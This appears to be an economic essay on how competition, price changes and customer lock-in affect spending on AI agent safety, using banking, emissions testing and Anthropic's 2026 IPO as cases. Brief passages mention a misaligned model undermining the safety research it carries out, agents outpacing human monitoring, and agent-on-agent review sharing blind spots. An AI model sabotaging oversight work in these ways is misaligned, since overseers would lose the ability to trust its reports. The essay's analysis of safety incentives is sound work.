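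Keeley found that large banks with more valuable charters held more capital to absorb losses and paid less to borrow from uninsured lenders, which suggests those lenders considered them safer. But he inferred a charter's value from the ratio of the bank's market value to the book value of its assets, and good management could both raise that ratio and reduce risk. Later studies of charter values and risk-taking have had mixed results.

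The theory is disputed too. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which competition makes banks choose safer loans, because thin margins bring them closer to failure. The banks still fail more often, because they have less profit to absorb losses. A price war among AI companies could similarly make each company more careful with its agents but more likely to go bankrupt, leaving deployers with software that nobody maintains.

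By Keeley's reasoning, a leading AI provider should be cautious because it has enormous future profits to lose. A reseller that barely breaks even has much less to lose. A deployer whose clients bear the losses has a similar incentive to gamble, even though agents have no equivalent of deposit insurance.

### Emissions tests that customers want to pass

Unlike airline passengers, who want a safe flight, many drivers want a lenient emissions test. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 private facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a clear reason to be lenient. Facilities don't choose their locations at random, so differences between neighbourhoods might explain part of the pattern.

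Bennett and colleagues argue that competition is especially likely to encourage illegal leniency when rules restrict price competition, because garages that can't offer cheaper vehicle tests can still compete by making them easier to pass. Low prices didn't cause the leniency. Price competition might have reduced it by giving garages another way to attract customers.

Stricter limits didn't solve it either. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how Volkswagen also cheated, by fitting cars with devices that could detect a likely test and change how the car ran. It also reports research linking fiercer competition between carmakers with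 more cheating.

Agent users often want less checking too, like the Claude Code users who turned off approval requests. A provider could attract these users with an agent that interrupts them less, whatever it charges per token. Companies that certify agents for insurers could face the same pressure as the garages. If deployers can choose their inspector, an inspector that fails too many agents will lose business.

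### Which industry do agents resemble?

The table compares the five industries with AI agents on four features that affect how strongly a company has to care about safety.

| Industry | Can the buyer see the harm? | When it appears | Who bears it | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing | Only on their own ride | Immediately | Riders and other road users | Partial: many taxi rules didn't apply |
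| Airlines | Crashes, but not poor maintenance | Sometimes long after a cut in spending | Passengers, crew and the airline | Yes |
| Workplaces | Rarely | Often one or two years after the company takes on debt | Mostly workers | Yes |
| Banks | Hardly, and insured depositors needn't look | When loans go bad | The deposit insurer, uninsured lenders and shareholders | Yes |
| Emissions tests | Hardly, and many prefer leniency | Gradually | Everyone who breathes the air | Yes, but testers evade it |
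| AI agents | Depends on the task | Minutes to years | The deployer, its clients or strangers | Patchy |

A software company that uses an agent to manage its own database is in a similar position to an airline. A serious failure is obvious and the company bears much of the loss, so it has a reason to pay for safeguards if it can afford them. Using an agent to assess insurance claims is more like emissions testing, because the insurer gets a quick decision while other people bear most of the harm from errors.

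Drivers, like small deployers of agents, can be judgment-proof even when the harm they cause is obvious. Anderson and Davis note that the minimum liability insurance American states require of drivers is usually $30,000 or less for each person injured. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $10.9 million. A driver with $30,000 of cover and no other assets who killed someone would pay about 0.3 per cent of that amount.

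A minimum standard works only if somebody can check whether companies meet it. Airlines can't easily hide a crash, as Rose points out, but a garage can alter a test result without leaving an obvious sign. Agents fall between these two cases because an independent inspector could check an agent's actions from a complete record, but most of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index don't provide one.

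## How would price rises or lock-in change spending on safety?

A price rise leaves deployers less money to check their agents, and providers have less to spend on safety if prices fall faster than costs. Customers with rising bills in 2026 capped their spending, changed default models and made better use of caching. Nobody has measured whether they also cut testing or monitoring. Lock-in could make providers less afraid of losing customers after an accident, but it could also give them steadier profits and more time to be careful.

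### Who has less money to spend

If each of the deployer's 180 weekly tasks were a long agent run that used $20 of tokens, it would spend $3,600 a week on tokens and $2,400 on its 40 hours of human review. If token prices then rose by half, the tokens for the same runs would cost $5,400 a week.

The table compares four responses, using the earlier formula for the chance of an accident. The last row assumes that a cheaper model keeps the token bill at $3,600 but causes accidents in 3 per cent of unreviewed tasks instead of 2 per cent.

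| Response | Tasks a week | Review per task | Weekly spending | Expected accidents a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the higher bill | 180 | 13 minutes | $7,800 | 0.95 |
| Keep every task and cut review | 180 | 3 minutes | $6,000 | 2.6 |
| Keep the reviewers and cut tasks | 120 | 20 minutes | $6,000 | 0.32 |
| Use a cheaper model | 180 | 13 minutes | $6,000 | 1.4 |

A deployer that holds its spending at $6,000 could therefore end up with a third of its previous accidents or nearly three times as many. Cutting review saves $1,800 a week compared with paying the higher bill, but it adds 1.6 accidents, which at $5,500 each would cost the deployer about $9,000. Cutting review saves the deployer money overall only if each accident costs it less than about $1,100, most likely because other people bear the rest of the harm.

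The size of the price rise matters too. If the tasks were ordinary 67-cent coding jobs, the 4 per cent rise that Anthropic needed to cover its costs would add $5 to the weekly bill, the cost of five minutes of a reviewer's time. Prices 2.6 times as high, which OpenAI needed in 2025, would add only $193, or about three hours of review. If the tasks were the $20 runs, those prices would add $5,760, more than twice what the deployer spends on reviewers.

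A provider has the opposite problem when prices fall faster than costs. The hypothetical provider sells 100 million tasks a year at 67 cents each and spends 40 cents serving each one, which leaves $27 million for everything else. Suppose competition cuts its price by 30 per cent while its serving cost falls by only 10 per cent. It would then keep 11 cents a task and need to sell almost 250 million tasks to earn the same $27 million. With a demand elasticity of 0.7 or 1.1, it would sell about 128 million or 148 million tasks and keep $14 million to $16 million. Its safety team would have at least a quarter more activity to monitor, with 40 to 48 per cent less gross profit to pay for the work.

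The provider's customers, meanwhile, pay less per task and could spend the difference on checking. So a price change usually leaves one side with less money and the other with more. Both can lose if computing becomes more expensive, because the provider then has to raise prices just to keep its margin. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 shows how that could begin.

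### What customers did when bills rose

Metered prices were stable or falling in 2026, so most large bills came from heavier use. Customers' reactions to those bills are therefore indirect evidence of what a price correction would do, but a finance department that has run out of money may respond similarly in either case.

The best-known case is Uber, which used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Uber had ranked teams by their use of AI tools, according to Fortune (2026). "I'm back to the drawing board," its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told Bratton for *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* (2026).

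The $1,500 monthly spending cap that followed applies separately to each coding tool, so an engineer who uses both Cursor and Claude Code could spend $3,000 a month, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026).

By August, Naga said Uber had solved the problem with engineering. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) lists the changes: better caching, a different default model setting, efficiency tests of new models, and a display that shows engineers their hourly spending. Four times as many employees now used the most advanced tools, and the cost per token had fallen. Naga wrote that Uber had not restricted access, which is hard to reconcile with the cap, although a cap that high would affect few people. Naga did not say whether Uber's total computing use had risen or fallen. If its total bill fell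 while the number of users quadrupled, spending per user must have dropped by more than three quarters.

These savings carry different risks. Better caching is the safest, because the model receives the same text and does the same work. The 67-cent coding task would have cost $1.15 if a tenth of the cached text had been charged as new input, so fixing such a caching fault would cut the bill by 42 per cent. A cheaper default model may make more mistakes, and the risk depends on which tasks engineers leave on the default.

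A cap could also weaken checking, because automated reviews by the same coding tool presumably count towards the $1,500. An engineer close to the limit would then have to choose between finishing another feature and having a second agent check the last one. A company could avoid this by giving reviews a separate allowance.

Spending controls can also act as safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reports an AI consultant's story about a finance chief whose company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is second-hand and names no company. If it is true, the money would have paid for about 750 million average coding tasks. A company that fails to notice spending on that scale probably has little idea what its agents are doing, but a spending limit would at least have stopped them.

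Other customers reacted in several ways:

- **Less use.** Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations had pulled back because of the cost. Ramp's heaviest spenders also spent less per employee in August.
- **Cheaper models.** Ramp's customers had begun moving away from the most advanced models by September. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" for Anthropic.
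- **Fewer incentives to spend.** Meta and Amazon stopped ranking their staff by token use in May.

The evidence is strongest that companies are moving to cheaper models. There is much less evidence that they are pulling back from agents in general, since Uber widened access and total token use kept growing.

There is no comparable evidence on testing and monitoring. Naga's list of savings doesn't include reviewers, test suites or logs, so Uber may have left them alone or omitted them from the list. The closest measurements come from the software company that He and colleagues studied, where human review became less common and automated review more common as output grew. But that company set no limit on tokens, so its records don't show what happens to checking when a budget runs out.

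Uber could use its own data to test whether tighter budgets reduce checking. It could compare how much review code received before and after June, both for engineers who kept reaching the cap and for those who spent $300 a month and so weren't limited by it. This test would work only if the heavy users' habits weren't already changing for other reasons.

### Anthropic's fixed bills and flexible customers

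Anthropic commits to buying computing years ahead, but charges its customers by the token. Kahn reports from the prospectus that the company has committed to at least $475 billion of cloud computing, of which $389.9 billion will go to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. Chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion. Anthropic must pay much of this even if its customers use little.

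About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed by contract to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which is less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic's cloud commitments are 44 times that amount.

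A provider in this position needs growth. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it must gain customers and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash to meet its commitments. It also warned that it might have to cut token prices. If it had charged 10 per cent less for tokens in the third quarter and sold the same number, its operating loss would have grown from $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion.

Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that if Anthropic misses certain payments, it could default on other agreements, which might force it to repay debts early and threaten its access to computing. The company says it has underestimated its computing needs in the past, and that overestimating them now would leave expensive equipment underused.

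Fixed payments make some kinds of caution more expensive. Suppose Anthropic delayed a release for six weeks and lost 5 per cent of its revenue during that time, or about $390 million at the third quarter's rate. If it could stop paying for the unused chips, it would offset between $60 million and $215 million of that loss, based on the earlier estimates of its serving cost, but fixed payments rule out that saving.

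The same contracts make other kinds of safety work cheaper. When customers leave chips idle, running safety tests on them costs little more than the electricity. When the chips are in full use, each hour of testing displaces paying customers. A fall in demand could therefore give Anthropic's researchers more computing power for safety work while leaving the company less money to pay them.

Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch by selling multi-year contracts that customers can't cancel. Customers promise to spend a minimum amount in exchange for a discount on tokens.

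A minimum spending commitment changes what an extra task costs the customer. Suppose a company commits to spending $1 million a year in return for a 20 per cent discount, which brings the average coding task down to 54 cents. The 1.5 million tasks it needs cost about $804,000. It owes the other $196,000 anyway, so extra tokens are free until it has used up that amount, as they are on a flat-rate plan. A manager could use them on tasks that are hardly worth doing. But they would also cover a great many automated reviews, so the commitment could make checking easier to justify.

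It makes suspending the agents harder to justify, though. If the company found a serious fault and suspended them for three months, it would still owe Anthropic $250,000 for that period.

### How tight is the squeeze?

For now, Anthropic has plenty of money. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and sold about 956 million of them, raising $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold another 24 million. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the combined $81.3 billion broke the IPO record SpaceX set in June, and the shares rose on their first day.

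Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed the prospectus. Money from the new shares would bring that to about $210 billion, or 44 per cent of its cloud commitments, before counting any future revenue. Anthropic doesn't have to choose between paying for safety tests and paying its staff, as a struggling reseller of agents might. It would face that kind of financial pressure if demand fell well short of its plans for several years.

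The filing also describes pressures other than money. Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on having the most capable models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as Mills reports. Anthropic adds that agents could work faster than people can monitor them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) reports that the company's safety decisions involve commercial goals and competitive pressure, and that a harmful event could drive customers away.

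Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings aren't forecasts, but they do confirm that Anthropic sees the conflict that critics describe. Anthropic doesn't give a dollar figure for safety work in any of the warnings, or say that it would cut that work if token prices fell.

Anthropic has disclosed that Claude performs a growing share of its research, including its safety research, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A provider with thin margins could save money by having its own models do more of this work and hiring fewer people, but Anthropic warns that a misaligned model could undermine the research it carries out. A deployer saves money in a similar way when it has one agent review another, and the review fails in the same way if both agents tend to miss the same problems.

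Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety, and concluded in October that the company would not slow down on its own. A month later, it did slow down a little, announcing a six-week delay to its next model eleven days after its shares began trading. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

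So the share sale didn't immediately make Anthropic less cautious. It may even have helped, since a company with $79 billion of new money can afford to wait. But the announcement came before Anthropic had reported a quarter as a public company, and shareholders' patience would matter more after a bad one. Safety work competes with both spending on new technology and delivering results to investors. Forrester expected the sale to force a choice between those two, with the technology spending perhaps made at a loss.

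### How easily can customers leave?

On OpenRouter, developers can switch models by changing one line of code, and they often do. Zhang and colleagues followed 62 leading model versions from four weeks after launch, when developers had had time to try them. The typical version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and three quarters within 20, and kept about 4 per cent of its initial share after a year.

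Most of these customers switched to a rival's newer model instead of upgrading to the same company's next one. Rivals' newer models took about four fifths of the lost share, or two thirds under a different definition of a leading model. Developers mainly left for more capable models, and lower prices explained almost none of the switching. They switched within existing applications, so the pattern doesn't just come from old applications closing and new ones opening.

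How quickly a leading version loses share depends on the work. In programming, one version's share halved in nine weeks. In role-play that took seven months, and in translation the share didn't fall at all. A stable share doesn't prove lock-in, because a customer who is satisfied with an old model has little reason to leave even when leaving is easy.

A version can also lose market share without its sales falling much. The market grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, and the median version still on sale after a year earned only about 8 per cent less than at the start.

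OpenRouter attracts people who want to be able to switch. The data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts, and Zhang and colleagues expect those with tested integrations to switch more slowly. The table lists what such a company would have to redo if it switched.

| What ties the customer | What it has to redo or give up | What makes leaving easier |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors to internal systems | Permissions and tests for each connection | Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol |
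| Stored data | Past conversations, uploaded files and notes the agent relies on | Keeping the originals in the company's own systems |
| Agent-specific tooling | Instructions, approval rules and automated checks written for one agent | Tools that work with several models |
| Cloud contracts | Security approval, billing arrangements and volume discounts | A cloud company that sells several providers' models |
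| Minimum-spend contracts | Payments to the old provider until the contract ends | Short terms or a right to leave early |

Suppose a company has 100 engineers who each use $218 of tokens a month, for a yearly bill of about $262,000. A rival provider offers the same quality for 30 per cent less, which would save $78,000 a year. If rewriting and testing the company's agents costs $120,000, recovering that money would take 18 months. By then both models would probably be obsolete, so the company stays with its current provider.

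Customers can leave a provider most easily when it retires the model they use, because they have to test a new one anyway. Zhang and colleagues find that developers announce a version's retirement after a median of 11 months and stop serving it after 16. If moving to the same provider's next version costs $80,000 in tests, moving to a cheaper rival costs only $40,000 more, and the lower price repays that in about six months.

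Careful testing creates lock-in, because a hospital that has checked an agent against thousands of past cases would have to repeat the work if it changed models. If a provider raised its prices, its most careful customers would find it hardest to leave, whereas a company that does no testing could switch in a minute. Frequent switching also makes safety harder to maintain, because a company that moved to the best model every 12 weeks would have to run about four rounds of tests a year or skip some.

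Customers know about these risks. Michael Levine, finance chief at the software company Fireblocks, told Axios that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet on AI, because a rival could overtake everyone with its next model. That attitude will make multi-year contracts harder to sell. But companies can become dependent on a provider without signing such a contract. Forrester suggests that Anthropic might buy into partners' software, put Claude inside it and block other models. A company could then end up relying on Claude because of its software supplier's decision.

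### Does lock-in weaken safety or pay for it?

Lock-in could reduce a provider's incentive to spend on safety, because customers who can't leave keep paying after an accident. In the earlier example, a $50 million testing programme saved a provider an expected $60 million (a 5-percentage-point lower chance of losing $2 billion in sales, at a 60 per cent margin). If three quarters of the customers behind those sales couldn't leave, the expected saving would drop to $15 million and the provider would lose money on the programme.

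On the other side, a customer who might stay for years is worth more to keep. The expected saving is

*saving = d × S × f × y × m*

where *d* is the reduction in the chance of an accident, *S* the yearly sales at risk, *f* the share of those sales from customers who can leave, *y* the number of years of sales the provider loses when they go, and *m* its margin. The table keeps *d*, *S* and *m* as they were and ignores interest.

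| Customers | Share who can leave | Years of sales lost | Expected saving | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to leave, and likely to go after a year anyway | 100% | 1 | $60m | Yes |
| Mostly locked in, one year | 25% | 1 | $15m | No |
| Mostly locked in, three years | 25% | 3 | $45m | No |
| Mostly locked in, five years | 25% | 5 | $75m | Yes |
| Five-year customers who can leave after a serious accident | 100% | 5 | $300m | Yes |

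Lock-in makes the provider more careful only if it lengthens the average customer's stay by more than it reduces the share who can leave.

Lock-in could also reduce the revenue a provider loses by delaying a release. On OpenRouter, a leading version loses about 7 per cent of its remaining share each week. A provider that held back a finished model for six weeks of tests would miss the weeks when that share was highest, losing about 34 per cent of the total share the model would accumulate over its life. If customers moved as slowly as they do in role-play, it would lose only 13 per cent. The proportion of revenue lost would be smaller in both cases, because the market is growing and the provider could keep selling its previous model. Still, a provider has more reason to finish testing if it expects its customers to wait.

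Secure profits can also pay for safety work. Cohn and Wardlaw found fewer injuries at companies with more cash, and Keeley's theory predicts that a bank with valuable future profits will avoid risks that could lose them. But a provider can spend those profits on anything, including competing to build more capable models.

Anthropic's rules slightly encourage long-term thinking. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. An independent trust can elect most of its directors, and its founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, so impatient investors can't easily take control. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks better suited to governing a company than to overseeing AI safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that keeping control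 of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. The founders' votes protect their freedom to hold a model back but don't require them to do so.

Customers who are free to leave don't always reward safety either, because they notice a false alarm that stops their work more easily than an attack that a safeguard prevented. Before its share sale, Anthropic advertised new models with 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic may have made its safeguards more accurate, in which case customers lost nothing, or it may have let more dangerous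 requests through. The number of interventions doesn't show which happened, and a customer choosing between the two products would mostly notice which one interrupted less.

When customers can't easily switch, a provider can add a cautious safeguard that annoys them and still keep their business. Whether it does so depends on whether it worries more about an accident or about complaints.

Contract terms could combine the benefits of lock-in and easy switching. A hospital could sign for five years but keep the right to leave without penalty after a serious safety failure. The provider would have steady revenue to plan around but would still lose the customer if it was careless, as in the last row of the table. The two sides would have to define a serious failure in advance, and the hospital would need records good enough to prove one. A large customer might be able to negotiate such a clause.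 A small firm that buys tokens from a price list could not, but it usually has no long contract to leave.

Evidence on whether customers leave after an accident would help decide between the arguments. Contract renewal dates offer a fair comparison, because when a provider next has a serious failure, some customers' contracts will happen to expire within months while others will have two years left. If many customers in the first group leave and the second group's spending doesn't fall, lock-in is protecting the provider from the consequences of the failure.

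Outsiders could also watch what providers do with their safety budgets as more revenue becomes secure. Anthropic already discloses how much its customers have committed to spend, which shows how fast long contracts are growing. It would also have to publish what it spends on safety and how many days it tests each model. If those figures fell relative to revenue as the commitments grew, the worry that providers neglect safety once customers are locked in would look justified. If they rose, the case that secure revenue lets providers plan further ahead and invest in safety would be stronger. A new law or a frightening incident could change Anthropic's safety budget at the same time, so a provider whose customers can still leave easily would have to publish the same figures for comparison.
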